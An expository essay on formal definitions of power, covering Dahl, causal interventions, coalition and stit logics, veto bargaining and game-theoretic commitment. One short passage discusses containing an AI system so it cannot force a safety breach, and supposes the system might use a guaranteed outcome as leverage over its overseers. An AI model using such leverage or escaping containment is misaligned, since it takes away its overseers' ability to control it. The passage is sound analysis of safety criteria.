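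Simon's definition therefore gives a direction only once we have chosen the equations, and we need a reason for that choice. Simon accepted this, writing in a passage from *Models of Man* (1957), reproduced on AZ Quotes, that his concepts refer to a model and not to the "real" world it is meant to describe. Still, his approach makes the dispute more precise. Two people who disagree about whether the employer or the union has control can each write down their equations and see which equations would change under an intervention.

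Balzer (1992), in *A theory of power in small groups*, takes a different approach and treats "partial cause" as a basic term that he does not define. One event is a partial cause of another if it contributes to it, perhaps along with other causes. In his definition, person i exerts power over person j when:

1. i performs an act a, and j later performs an act b.
2. When i acts, i intends j to do b, and j does not intend to do it.
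3. When i acts or when j acts, at least one of them believes that a is a partial cause of b.

The second condition excludes Dahl's man on the street corner, because the drivers already intend to keep right. Balzer includes the third to rule out coincidences. In his example, someone calls the police to remove a car that is blocking a garage. Before the police arrive, the owner drives away for reasons of his own. The caller wanted this to happen and acted to bring it about, but did not exert power over the owner.

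The third condition doesn't quite achieve this, because it requires only a belief. Suppose the caller assumes that the owner saw him on the telephone as the owner drives away. If the owner had not yet intended to leave when the caller phoned, all three conditions hold and the caller counts as having exerted power, even though the call had no effect. Requiring a to be an actual partial cause of b would fix this. Balzer's belief condition may be useful for describing how people in a group see each other, but it allows someone to exert power just by being wrong about causes.

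Balzer requires more for force, as when a mother makes a baby swallow medicine. The event a must be a full cause, meaning that no other event contributes to b, and j must intend not to do b. He also mentions a version based on probability, in which a full cause produces its effect with probability 1. By that standard, lighting A's lamp is not a full cause of the gate's opening, since on its own it opens the gate only half the time. But A can still guarantee the result if A sees the other lamp first, so a definition based on single acts misses some very reliable control.

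### When the other agent's policy changes too

The guard follows a fixed rule, but people often change their policies in response to someone else's. Suppose a city orders its policeman to stop fining drivers who ignore his signals. On the first morning the drivers don't know about the order, so they still turn when he signals. A month later they know, and most go straight ahead. The effect of the order depends on whether the drivers have had a chance to change their policies.

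*Reasoning about causality in games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) developed a framework for cases like this, called structural causal games. An ordinary causal model specifies how each variable depends on its causes. In a causal game, some variables are decisions, and the model leaves open how they depend on their causes until the agents choose. Other variables represent the agents' payoffs. The framework can also include each agent's decision rule as a variable. An arrow can then run from the policeman's rule about fines to the drivers' rule about signals, in addition to the arrow from a particular signal to a particular turn.

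These arrows may form a loop, because each agent's best policy can depend on the other's, as with the employer who cuts the bonus when overtime rises. A game may then have several equilibria. Hammond and colleagues therefore ask about all of them at once, for example whether setting a variable to some value would raise an agent's expected payoff in every Nash equilibrium.

Suppose Dahl's man on the corner calls out "left" or "right" each morning, all the drivers can hear him, and they care most about keeping to the same side as everyone else. In one equilibrium, everyone keeps right regardless of what he says. In another, everyone follows his command, since a driver who expects the others to keep left when the man says "left" does best to keep left too. Intervening on his command has no effect on the traffic in the first equilibrium but changes which side everyone drives on in the second.

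So he has control in some equilibria but not in others. The payoffs and the available acts are the same in both cases, but the drivers expect different things of each other. Someone who knew only the rules of the game could not say whether he has power over the drivers.

Answering such questions requires more assumptions than an ordinary causal model does. We have to know or assume how the agents choose their policies, for example that each chooses a best reply. If drivers respond to a change in the fines out of habit, or misjudge what other drivers will do, the calculated equilibria may predict the intervention's effects poorly.

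### Being able to control something and having a reason to

An agent may be able to control something that it has no reason to control. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) distinguish the two using a causal model with one decision-maker and a payoff. They aim to predict how people and artificial agents will behave, given their goals and environment.

In the main example, a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test decides whether to put a lecture online. Suppose the average score is 70 if the lecture is not online. Putting it online would add 4 points because students could watch it again, but the resulting drop in attendance would reduce the average by 10. The average would then be 64, so the lecturer does better by keeping the lecture offline.

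To test whether the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance, we keep the lecture offline but imagine attendance falling to what it would have been if the lecture were online. The score is then 70 − 10 = 60 instead of 70. Because the score changes, the lecturer's decision affects the payoff partly through attendance. Carey and colleagues call this a control incentive, and later writers often call it an instrumental control incentive. Their full definition requires that, for every optimal policy, the agent could face some situation in which a different decision would change the expected payoff through that variable.

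Student illness also affects the scores. The lecturer would like to reduce it, but the decision about the lecture doesn't affect it, so the lecturer has no control incentive. An earlier definition by Tom Everitt and colleagues counted such cases as incentives, because it required only that the agent would benefit from being able to set the variable. By that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it cannot.

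Conversely, an agent can have control without a control incentive. If putting the lecture online also empties the corridor outside the hall, the lecturer can control how crowded the corridor is. But crowding there doesn't affect the test, so the lecturer has no incentive to control it.

In a causal graph, a control incentive is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the payoff. Control alone requires only the part of the path from the decision to the variable. Even when the whole path exists, there may be no incentive, because the effects along it can cancel out.

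Having power over someone is different from having a reason to use it. An inspector who does not care whether a shop opens may have the same power to close it as one who does, though their incentives help predict which of them will use it. The definition covers only a single decision by a single agent, so it does not cover a shopkeeper who changes policy in response to the inspector's policy.

### The case for using correlations anyway

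Because Dahl chose to avoid the philosophical problems of causation, researchers who disagree about what causation is can still calculate the same value of M from frequencies alone. Simon had already published his definition of causation, and Dahl cited another of Simon's papers as taking a similar approach to power. But Simon's definition requires a set of equations that someone has to justify, so Dahl's caution was understandable. Interventions are closer to the recipes for producing effects that Riker described as one notion of cause, although an intervention can be purely imaginary.

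Researchers can rarely intervene on the people whose power they study. Nobody could have tossed a coin to decide which treaties George supported, for example. But M is still a good measure of control when nothing influences both A's act and B's response and B's response does not influence A's act, because M and M(do) are then equal. If a rota made up months in advance decides when the policeman signals, the recorded difference in how many cars turn is probably close to the effect of his signal. When these conditions don't hold, observers can sometimes calculate M(do) from records by making further assumptions.

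M is also the right measure for someone who only wants to make a prediction. A journalist who learns how the chameleon will vote can predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether a bill will pass. The chameleon can't use the correlation to get a bill passed, although some decision theorists argue that in special cases an agent can control an outcome through an act that is evidence for it but doesn't cause it.

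Dahl ends his essay with a dialogue about whether a definition is worth having if the data for it rarely exist. One speaker proposes dropping the general concept and calling the practical measures "Power 1", "Power 2" and so on. The other replies that the ideal definition lets researchers see what is wrong with the measures they use. That is a good argument, but M(do) is a better ideal than M, at least for single acts. Judged against M(do), the Senate ranking is likely to place senators too high if they tend to join the winning side, and too low if they take up bills that would otherwise fail.

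## What can an agent force, and what can it only induce?

M(do) measures how far an agent can change the probability of an outcome. Game theorists often ask whether the agent can guarantee the outcome no matter what everyone else does, which is a stricter requirement.

### Forcing an outcome

There are two standard definitions of this ability. For two agents, A and B, and an outcome x, they are:

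- A is *α-effective* for x if A has a policy such that, for every policy of B, x happens.
- A is *β-effective* for x if, for every policy of B, A has a policy such that x happens.

Under α, A needs a single policy that works against everything B might do, while under β, A may need a different policy for each of B's policies.

The game of matching pennies shows why this matters. A and B each put down a penny at the same moment, heads or tails up. A wins if the pennies match, and B wins if they differ.

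| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays heads** | match | differ |
| **A plays tails** | differ | match |

Whichever side A plays, B can play the other, so A is not α-effective for a match. But for each of B's choices, A has a choice that would match it, so A is β-effective for a match. By the same reasoning, B is β-effective for the pennies to differ.

A and B can't both win, so A being β-effective for a match means that B can't prevent one, not that A can get one at will. If A were not β-effective for a match, B would have a policy that made the pennies differ no matter what A did. So A is β-effective for x exactly when B is not α-effective for the opposite of x. To guarantee a match, A would have to know B's choice before making its own, just as the agent with the lamp had to see the coin's lamp first.

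A can still guarantee a 1/2 probability of a match by tossing the penny, whatever B does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) describes logics for stating that a group can enforce an outcome with some probability p.

The definitions also apply to groups. In the encyclopedia's main example, the six founding members of the European Economic Community needed 12 votes to adopt an act that the Commission had proposed. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, so together they could force the act through, though none could alone.

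An agent that can't force an outcome may still be able to force its opposite, so *Beyond Ability* (Wang 2026) considers both. A committee member with a veto can't force a bill to pass but can force it to fail. An ordinary member of a large committee can do neither, which Wang calls full inability. An agent that can force either outcome has full control. When one agent has full control over something, everyone else together is fully unable to determine it. The reverse doesn't hold. In matching pennies, each player is fully unable to determine whether the coins match, so neither has full control.

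### Logics of ability

Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, proposed a formal language for these claims, now known as coalition logic. The formula ⟨C⟩φ means that the group C can ensure φ, in the sense of α-effectivity. Under the logic's rules, if A and B are separate groups, and A can ensure φ and B can ensure ψ, then together they can ensure both. Also, if A can ensure φ, the other agents can't ensure not-φ.

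Coalition logic expresses what a group can ensure at the next step. Alternating-time temporal logic can also express what a group can ensure eventually, or keep true for ever. *Model Theory and Proof Theory of Coalgebraic Predicate Logic* (2017) describes coalition logic as essentially the next-step part of alternating-time temporal logic.

"Can ensure" is a demanding standard over many rounds. Suppose A and B play matching pennies ten times. A can't ensure even one match, because B's choices might differ from A's every time. But if A tosses the penny in each round, the probability of no match is 1/1,024 whatever B does, so for most practical purposes A can get a match.

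The standard is also too easy to meet in one respect, because in coalition logic every agent can ensure anything that is bound to happen. If all the drivers will keep right whatever anyone does, Dahl's man on the street corner counts as able to ensure that they keep right.

This causes a problem for Wang's suggestion that designers who want to contain an AI system might require it to be fully unable to determine critical safety variables. The system would have to be unable to force a breach and also unable to guarantee that there is no breach, since it might use that guarantee as leverage. But if containment is perfect, a breach is impossible, and the system can trivially "ensure" that there is none. It is therefore not fully unable, so the safest possible design fails the requirement.

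Logics of "seeing to it that", or stit logics, offer a way round this. Nuel Belnap and colleagues developed them to describe agents whose choices narrow down the possible futures. In a version called deliberative stit, A sees to it that x when two conditions hold:

1. x happens in every future that A's choice leaves open.
2. x fails to happen in at least one future that was open before the choice.

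The man on the corner doesn't meet the second condition, because the drivers keep right in every possible future. The contained AI system doesn't meet it either.

However, the second condition requires only that the outcome could have been different, not that it would have been different without A. Suppose two officers each put a barrier across the same road, and either barrier is enough to close it. Each officer sees to it that the road is closed, because it could have stayed open if neither had acted. But if only one of them had acted, the road would still have been closed.

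### Inducing an act

A gunman who demands a wallet can't force his victim to hand it over, because the victim can refuse and take the consequences. In general, if B has at least two possible acts, A is never α-effective for B's doing a particular one, because α-effectiveness requires A to guarantee the result whatever B does, and B could do another act instead. Forcing is useful for defining control over outcomes and payoffs, but to control what B does, A has to remove some of B's options or give B a reason to choose one of them.

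*A mathematical theory of power* (De Luca, 2024) collects several definitions of power based on giving reasons. For Randall Bartlett, A has power over B if A can change B's decisions or welfare from what they would have been had A not existed or acted. In Pranab Bardhan's game-theoretic definition, A has power over B if A can alter the game, for instance its payoffs or the information in it, so that B's equilibrium outcome changes. Samuel Bowles gives a narrower condition that he considers sufficient for power, which is that A can affect B's acts by imposing or threatening sanctions, in ways that further A's interests, while B can't do the same to A.

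Suppose the victim, B, has a wallet worth 10, and a bullet would cost him 100. Firing costs the gunman, A, 5 because of the longer prison sentence he risks. A takes only what B hands over. What B should do depends on A's rule for when to fire:

| A's rule | B's payoff if he hands over the wallet | B's payoff if he refuses | B's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fire | −10 | 0 | Refuse |
| Fire whatever B does | −110 | −100 | Refuse |
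| Fire only if B refuses | −10 | −100 | Hand it over |

Under the rule "fire only if B refuses", A has power by all three definitions. B gives up the wallet, loses 10 and can't make a similar threat, while A gains 10. Under the rule "fire whatever B does", B keeps the wallet, as he would have without A, and A shoots him. A still has power by Bartlett's definition, because B is much worse off, and by Bardhan's, because the outcome has changed. A doesn't meet Bowles's condition, having neither changed B's act nor gained anything, but that condition is only sufficient, so failing it doesn't prove that A has no power.

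Bartlett's definition is so broad that it gives a customer power over B if he buys the last loaf just before B reaches the bakery. Baldwin, in *Power and Social Exchange*, accepts that ordinary purchases count as power in the broad sense. Someone who wants a loaf can pull a gun on the shopkeeper, beg, offer a million dollars or pay the price on the tag. Paying the price on the tag is usually the best value, but all four are attempts to get the shopkeeper to do something he would not otherwise do.

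Baldwin also objects to defining power as getting people to act against their will. Few professors would work on an assembly line for three dollars an hour, but most would for a million. It makes little sense to ask whether they are willing until we know the wage. A exercises power by changing what B would give up by complying or refusing.

This makes the gunman look like a shopkeeper, since he too offers B something in return for money. The difference lies in the baseline used to measure B's gains and losses. Handing over the wallet leaves B 10 worse off than on an ordinary evening, but 90 better off than if he were shot. Baldwin points out that "your money or your life" sounds less objectionable from a doctor whose patient will die without an expensive operation. He also mentions hostages who thank hijackers for letting them live, and suggests that they have had time to get used to the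 likelihood of death. Bartlett's definition has the advantage of fixing the baseline at what would happen without A, so B would keep both his money and his life without the gunman, while the patient would die without the doctor.

### Can the person under power gain from it?

De Luca's own model shows that someone under another's power can end up better off. In it, A has "actual power" over B to the extent that B acts for A's sake, which the model represents by giving A's payoff some weight in B's decisions. In one example, several peasants sell their labour to a landowner. The hourly wage is 20 minus the total number of hours worked, and each hour costs a peasant 1. The landowner wants as many hours as possible.

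With four peasants who each care only about their own profit, each works 3.8 hours in equilibrium and earns about 14.4. If one of them submits to the landowner, giving the landowner's payoff a weight of 0.8 and his own profit a weight of 0.2, he works 7 hours. This lowers the wage, and the others cut back to 3 hours. He then earns 21 and they earn 9 each. Submitting raises a peasant's earnings as long as nobody else does it. If all four submit, each earns about 2.8, because the wage is 1.6 instead of the 4.8 it would be if they all cared only about their own profit.

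The landowner makes no decisions in this model, so the weights show whose interests the peasants serve, but not whether the landowner did anything to bring this about. A baby whose mother gives up her sleep for it would also have actual power over her. De Luca treats the ability to make threats and promises separately, as "potential power", which is closer to what the gunman has.

### Does the victim make the real choice?

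In *Power and Profit in Hierarchical Organisations*, Mueller argues that a gunman A's power over his victim B comes from B's uncertainty about what A will do. If B knows that A will never fire, or that A will fire regardless, A can't command anything. This agrees with the table. But Mueller says A also can't command anything if B knows that A will fire if B refuses and won't if B complies. B then makes the real choice, between giving up his wallet and being killed, while A just carries out a programmed response.

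B's uncertainty can give A power. Suppose B believes that handing over the wallet is safe and that refusing carries a probability q of being shot. His expected loss is 100q if he refuses and 10 if he complies, so he complies if q is greater than 0.1. A gunman who would never fire can therefore get the wallet if B thinks there is an 11 per cent chance that he would.

But certainty doesn't remove A's power if A chose the rule. B chooses between −10 and −100, but A's rule gave him those options. If A's rule had been never to fire, B would have kept his wallet. By choosing instead to fire if B refuses, A changes B's act and lowers B's payoff, and the change is reliable because B knows the rule. A does have to be someone who will keep the rule, which B may doubt, since firing after a refusal would lower A's payoff by 5.

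Mueller's examples fit this reply quite well. In one, the gunman is a programmed robot. A robot that can't follow any other rule has no power over B, but whoever programmed it does. In another, two people have programmed responses, and a coin toss decides which of them gets the gun. Mueller says any power here lies with the person who flips the coin. More exactly, it would lie with someone who could choose how the coin landed.

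Mueller is right that B has some power too, because B's answer determines whether A fires. This doesn't conflict with A's power, because A's rule determines something else, namely whether the wallet changes hands.

Mueller also draws on Michel Crozier's 1964 study of a French monopoly, where work was entirely predictable except that the machines sometimes broke down. The operators had daily quotas, so they had to work harder after a breakdown. Only the mechanics could do repairs, which gave them power over the operators and even the supervisors. The mechanics scolded operators who tinkered with the machines, and the blueprints kept disappearing without explanation.

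The mechanics clearly depended on keeping other people ignorant of how to repair a machine, which is different from uncertainty about what a mechanic would do. An operator who could predict a mechanic's behaviour perfectly would still need him to fix her machine.

### Fixing a payoff without fixing an act

A gunman coerces B by making B's payoff depend on what B does, but an agent A can also make B's payoff almost independent of B's choices. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed this for two players who repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma indefinitely. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, A can set B's long-run average payoff to any number from 1 to 3.

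Suppose A wants B to average 2. A needs to remember only the last round and use the following policy:

| Last round | B's payoff | Probability that A cooperates next | Change in A's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| A cooperated, B defected | 5 | 1/4 | −3/4 |
| A defected, B cooperated | 0 | 1/2 | +1/2 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1/4 | +1/4 |

The last column is the probability that A cooperates next, minus 1 if A cooperated in the last round or minus 0 if A defected. In every row,

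change in A's cooperation = (2 − B's payoff) / 4

So A becomes less cooperative whenever B has received more than 2, and more cooperative whenever B has received less.

This works because the expected changes in A's probability of cooperating over n rounds add up to the probability that A cooperates in round n + 1 minus the probability that A cooperated in round 1. This difference must lie between −1 and 1. It also equals n × (2 − B's average expected payoff) / 4, so B's average expected payoff must be within 4/n of 2. After 400 rounds it is within 0.01 of 2, whatever policy B uses and however much B remembers.

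For a different target t, A can use a change of b × (t − B's payoff), where b is a small positive number. The target must be between 1 and 3 because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. A can't become more cooperative after both players cooperate, so t can't be more than 3, and A can't become less cooperative after both defect, so t can't be less than 1. Press and Dyson proved the result by making a determinant in their equations equal zero, and called such policies zero-determinant strategies.

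A fixes B's average payoff at 2 but leaves B free to act however it likes. If B always cooperates, A ends up cooperating two thirds of the time and B averages 3 × 2/3 = 2. If B always defects, A cooperates a quarter of the time and B averages 5 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 2. B therefore has no reason to prefer either policy, but its choice largely decides A's payoff, which averages about 3.67 if B always cooperates and 0.75 if B always defects. Press and Dyson also showed that A can't use this method to fix its own payoff.

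To influence B's acts, A has to let B's payoff vary. Press and Dyson suggest that A could slowly change the target according to some property of B's last 1,000 moves. A could reward B with a target near 3 for behaving as A wants and punish B with a target near 1 otherwise.

A can also use what Press and Dyson call extortion. Like the gunman, A sets a rule and leaves B to choose. A chooses a policy that makes A's gain above 1 equal to, say, three times B's gain above 1. B does best by always cooperating, which gives B an average of about 1.91 and A about 3.73. B can refuse and defect, but this hurts both of them. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum. Refusing is worthwhile only if A might notice and offer better terms, so a player who has fixed the policy and "gone to lunch" is in a strong position.

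*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against computers that used such policies. The computers controlled the payoffs as the theory predicts. When the game was long enough and people knew they were facing a computer, extortionate policies earned more than generous ones. More than half of the extortionate computers eventually averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

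A player can link the two payoffs without responding to the other player at all. *Individualistic attitudes in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma undermine evolutionary fitness* notes that cooperating with a fixed probability can also enforce such a relation in finitely repeated games. Suppose A decides by tossing a coin each round. Every time B defects instead of cooperating, B gains 1.5 on average and A loses 3.5, so the link rewards B for hurting A.

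### Does game theory leave out part of power?

In *Game theory and power theory*, Balzer (1992) thinks game theory can't capture the most important feature of power. Like Wartenberg, he holds that an agent A exercises power over an agent B by fundamentally changing B's action-environment, which he divides into B's alternatives, B's understanding of the situation and the value B places on each alternative. He also requires that A intend the change.

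In Balzer's example, someone discovers a politician's dark past, threatens to tell the local newspaper and so gets a job in the city administration. Before the threat, the politician was getting on with his work. Afterwards he can ignore the threat, prepare for a scandal, arrange the job or threaten the blackmailer in return. Balzer thinks most of these are new alternatives, because the politician would not have thought of them before.

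A game's rules are fixed, and Balzer counts the players' alternatives and payoffs among them. He argues that if exercising power means changing these, the theory of power contradicts a basic assumption of game theory. He thinks the two theories describe different sides of human behaviour, so he doesn't want either to replace the other.

The argument is weakest where it concerns alternatives. We can describe the blackmail as a longer game that starts with the blackmailer deciding whether to make the threat. The rules of the whole game never change, but the politician faces different options after a threat than he would have without one. Similarly, each state in Pauly's models has its own game, and playing it leads to a new state, so an act now can change what others are able to do later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes more recent logics with operators for giving an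 agent new actions or taking them away.

Balzer considers a related objection, that A seems able to coax B into cooperating by playing tit-for-tat, the policy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last act. He replies that both players choose their policies before the game begins, so B can respond to the list of policies open to A but not to the one A has chosen. This is correct when the players choose their policies simultaneously, but he is wrong to go on to claim that in game theory one player's behaviour can never cause another's. A policy such as "hand over the wallet if he threatens me" makes B's act depend on A's. Balzer's argument overlooks repeated moves, which he says at the start he won't deal with.

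His definition leaves open how large a change has to be to count as fundamental. It also doesn't require B to act differently, so a blackmailer whose victim ignores him has still exercised power if the threat changed the victim's situation enough.

Balzer's case is stronger for understanding and values. Standard game theory assumes that players already know what they could do, whereas the politician may never have considered retaliating until someone threatened him. Game theorists have since developed models of players who are unaware of some of their options, but the modeler still has to list those options in advance.

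Changes in values are harder to handle. Suppose a recruiter persuades a man who wanted a quiet life that he would rather be a soldier. Joining the army makes the man worse off by his old payoffs but better off by his new ones. Under Bartlett's definition, the recruiter would have power over him either way, because the man's decision has changed. But whether the recruiter helped or harmed him depends on which payoffs we use, and the game gives no basis for choosing between them.

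## Must the controlling agent act first?

Dahl argued for a time lag because the order of events can reveal who is really in charge, as in the case of a company president whose policies all came from the head of sales. He expected similar records of who acted first to clear up some of the mystery around White House aides such as Harry Hopkins and Sherman Adams.

His example is ambiguous. Suppose the head of sales has ten ideas a year and mentions only the four he expects the president to like. The president accepts all four. The head of sales always speaks first, but the president's tastes determine which policies the company adopts. An investigator would see the same sequence of events whether the head of sales was influencing the president or guessing what he wanted. To find out, we would have to change one man's wishes and see whether the policies changed. If a new president with different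 tastes starts hearing different proposals, the old president had power over the head of sales, even though the head of sales always acted first.

A cause can't come after its effect, so whatever gives A power over B must exist before B responds. That doesn't mean it has to be something A has done.

### A veto the president never uses

The usual counterexample to the requirement that the controlling agent act first is a legislature that passes only bills the president will sign. The president controls what the legislature passes, even though he never vetoes anything and always acts after it does.

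Suppose an agency's budget will be $20 million if no bill passes. Congress wants $120 million and the president wants $60 million. Each prefers amounts closer to its own figure, and Congress doesn't have the votes to override a veto. The president will accept anything up to $100 million, which is as far from his figure as $20 million is. Congress therefore passes a bill for $100 million and he signs it. Congress would have passed $120 million if he had no veto, so the president has cut the budget by $20 million even though his only action was to sign the bill.

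Cameron, a political scientist who studies veto bargaining, thinks this quiet moderation of legislation may matter even more than the important bills presidents have openly killed, delayed or reshaped.

Dahl's scheme can handle a president who threatens a veto, because the threat is then his act. But this president makes no threat. If we choose the veto as his act, we can't observe how Congress responds to it because it never happens, and if we choose his signature, it comes after the bill. Balzer's definition has the same problem because it also requires the controlled person to act after the controller. Statistical tests that rely on time order, such as Granger causality, can also miss this kind of control.

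Under Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, as Samuel and Zelditch (1986) put it in *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*, how often B complies depends on what B expects A to do rather than on what A actually does. B can form these expectations from its own experience of A, a third party's report, dealings with people like A, or a tradition it grew up in. For example, a Congress that has never dealt with a new president can still roughly guess from his party what he will veto. Samuel and Zelditch suspect that as expectations settle, A needs to make fewer open demands and threats, so its power becomes less visible while its effect grows. They admit that this began as an intuition, which they built their theory to explain.

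Anticipated reactions don't give A unlimited control. The political scientists Kiewiet and McCubbins find that the veto lets a president hold spending down but not push it up. Suppose the president wants $120 million for an agency and Congress wants $60 million. Congress passes $60 million, and the president signs because a veto would leave the agency with only $20 million. Congress can therefore ignore any threat to veto the bill and hold out for more.

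This asymmetry depends on what happens if no bill passes. If the budget would otherwise stay at $110 million, the president would veto a bill for $60 million and so prevent Congress from cutting spending below $110 million.

An anticipated reaction is also hard to recognise from the outside. A signed bill for $100 million looks the same if Congress simply decided that $100 million is the right amount. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, points out that we have to treat preferences as fixed for at least a while. Otherwise, we could never tell whether someone accepted a proposal because they lacked the power to get a better one or because they changed their mind.

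### Making preferences the cause

*Some questions about the concept of power* (Nagel, 1968) criticizes Dahl for requiring a positive action by A and a demonstrable connection between A and B. Nagel argued that these conditions exclude both anticipated reactions and influence through manipulating information. For example, an aide might change a president's decision by leaving a report out of his folder. Nagel proposed modifying Harsanyi's extension of Dahl's measure to allow for both.

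His 1975 book, *The Descriptive Analysis of Power*, went further and defined power as a causal relation between an agent's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. This definition doesn't include any act by A. In the budget example, a president who wanted $50 million instead of $60 million would accept at most $80 million, so Congress would pass $80 million instead of $100 million. The president's preferences affect the bill, so he has power over it.

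Dahl was already moving in this direction. He avoided the question of causation in 1957, but in his encyclopedia article *Power* (1968) he wrote that power relations can be viewed as a particular kind of causal relation. He still described them there as the dependence of one party's behaviour on another's, and only later replaced the controlling party's behaviour with its preferences.

A drawback of the change is that the officer who slows traffic by stopping for lunch in his patrol car has no power over the drivers under Nagel's definition, because they slow down at his presence regardless of his preferences.

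Nagel's definition seems to restore the rule that the cause comes first, because the president has his preferences before Congress votes. But they affect the vote only by way of what Congress believes about them:

president's preferences → evidence about them → Congress's belief → bill

We can intervene at different points in this chain to show that the bill depends on what Congress believes about the president's preferences. If the president privately lowers his figure to $50 million the night before the vote, Congress still passes $100 million, and he vetoes it. If a newspaper wrongly reports that he has lowered his figure, Congress passes $80 million.

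B's beliefs about A aren't enough to define A's power without A's preferences, although Nagel gave such beliefs a central place in his theory. According to Samuel and Zelditch, he explained Friedrich's rule by assuming that B weighs each possible result by how likely B thinks it is. If Congress believes whatever the newspaper prints, then the editor controls the size of the budget, and the president doesn't, because the bill would be the same whatever he wanted. His veto still limits Congress, because without it Congress would ignore the newspaper and pass $120 million.

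Under Nagel's definition, A doesn't have to act later either. Suppose Congress votes the day before an election and writes a bill to suit the candidate it expects to win, who wants $60 million. If he had wanted $50 million, the bill would have provided less. His preferences therefore affected the bill, even if he loses the next day and never gets a veto.

### Moves that the other player can see

Game theorists order moves by what each player knows when choosing. If A puts a penny under a cup at noon and B puts one down at one o'clock without looking under the cup, the game is the same as if they had moved at the same time. But if B looks before choosing heads or tails, B can decide whether the pennies match, despite moving second.

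Moving first can also be an advantage, as in a standard example from economics. Two firms sell the same product and have no costs. Firm 1 makes q1 units and Firm 2 makes q2, and the price at which they can sell everything is:

price = 12 − q1 − q2

Firm 2's profit is q2 × (12 − q1 − q2), which is highest when q2 = (12 − q1)/2. So for every two extra units it expects Firm 1 to make, Firm 2 makes one fewer. Firm 1's best reply to Firm 2 has the same form. If the firms choose at the same time, the only equilibrium is for each to make 4 units. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

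Now suppose Firm 1 builds its stock in January, and Firm 2 sees it before choosing in February. Firm 1 knows that Firm 2 will make (12 − q1)/2 units, so the price will also be (12 − q1)/2. Firm 1's profit is then q1 × (12 − q1)/2, which is highest when q1 = 6. Firm 2 then makes 3 units.

| | Firm 1 makes | Firm 2 makes | Price | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
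| Firm 1 goes first, and Firm 2 sees | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Firm 1 goes first, but Firm 2 can't see | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |

In the last row, Firm 1 still chooses a month earlier but gains nothing from it. If it secretly made 6 units, Firm 2 would still expect it to make 4 and would make 4 itself. The price would fall to 2, and Firm 1 would earn 12 instead of 16. Acting first gives Firm 1 control over Firm 2's output only if Firm 2 sees how much Firm 1 has made.

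Firm 2 can reverse the advantage if it can bind itself to a policy before January and show it to Firm 1. For example, it might promise to make 6 units if Firm 1 makes 3 or fewer, and otherwise to make enough to push the price down to 0. Firm 1 then does best by making 3 units and earning 9, while Firm 2 makes 6 and earns 18. Firm 2 therefore controls Firm 1's output even though Firm 1 acts first.

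This works only if Firm 1 believes the promise. If Firm 1 made 6 units anyway, Firm 2 would earn 9 by making 3 units and nothing by flooding the market. Without some way to bind itself, Firm 2 is in the same position as the president who threatens to veto a bill he would rather sign.

### When the view is slightly blurred

In practice, Firm 2 might see Firm 1's stock imperfectly, perhaps through a spy who is usually right. The economist Kyle Bagwell showed in 1995 that even a small chance of error can completely destroy Firm 1's advantage, provided that neither firm randomises and the spy could make any possible report whatever Firm 1 does.

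To see why, suppose there were an equilibrium in which Firm 1 makes 6 units. In equilibrium, Firm 2 correctly expects this, so it treats any other report from the spy as a mistake and makes 3 units whatever the spy reports. But then Firm 1 does better to make 4.5 units, which earns it 20.25 instead of 18, so Firm 1 making 6 units can't be an equilibrium. The same argument rules out everything except 4 units each, which is the result when Firm 2 sees nothing.

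The result is surprising because it holds even if the spy makes only one mistake in a million. It also depends heavily on the assumption that neither player randomises, as a smaller game shows. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, use these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B plays left | B plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **A plays bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

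Top is better for A whatever B does, so if they choose at the same time, A plays top, B plays left, and A gets 2. If A goes first and B sees the move clearly, A plays bottom, B replies with right, and A gets 3.

Suppose B sees A's move correctly 99 times in 100. By Bagwell's argument, the only equilibrium without randomising is for A to play top and B to play left. In another equilibrium, A plays bottom about 98 per cent of the time and top otherwise. B plays right after seeing bottom, and about 49 per cent of the time after seeing top. Because A sometimes plays top, B has a reason to take it seriously when it sees top. A's average payoff is about 2.99, almost as much as if B saw the move perfectly.

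Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens showed in 1997 that such equilibria exist in a wide range of games. Whether moving first gives A control when B observes the move slightly imperfectly therefore depends on which equilibrium the players expect. The randomising equilibrium keeps A's advantage, but it requires B to choose between left and right with precise probabilities only to keep A indifferent.

### Visible and hidden interventions

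Mishra and colleagues use causal games, the framework described earlier in which an agent's decision rule can be a variable. They represent a commitment as an intervention on A's decision rule. The outcome depends on whether B sees the intervention before choosing its own rule.

If A commits to bottom and B sees this, B plays right and A gets 3. If the commitment is hidden, B chooses as in the original game and plays left, so A gets 1. (Mishra and colleagues give 2 for the hidden case, but their payoff table gives 1.) We can calculate M(do) for B's playing right, comparing bottom with top:

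Visible: P(right | do(bottom)) − P(right | do(top)) = 1 − 0 = 1

Hidden: P(right | do(bottom)) − P(right | do(top)) = 0 − 0 = 0

A does the same thing in both cases, but has complete control over B's act in one and none in the other. The notation do(bottom) is therefore incomplete when the other agent can adapt, because we also have to state who knows about the intervention.

A can do even better by committing to a coin toss between top and bottom. B then expects 0.5 from left and 1 from right, so B plays right, and A averages 3.5. The best commitment is to play top almost two thirds of the time, which gives A about 3.67. B doesn't need to see the result of the toss, so A could toss the coin after B has moved. A controls B's act here by showing B the rule beforehand, and A's own act can come after B's.

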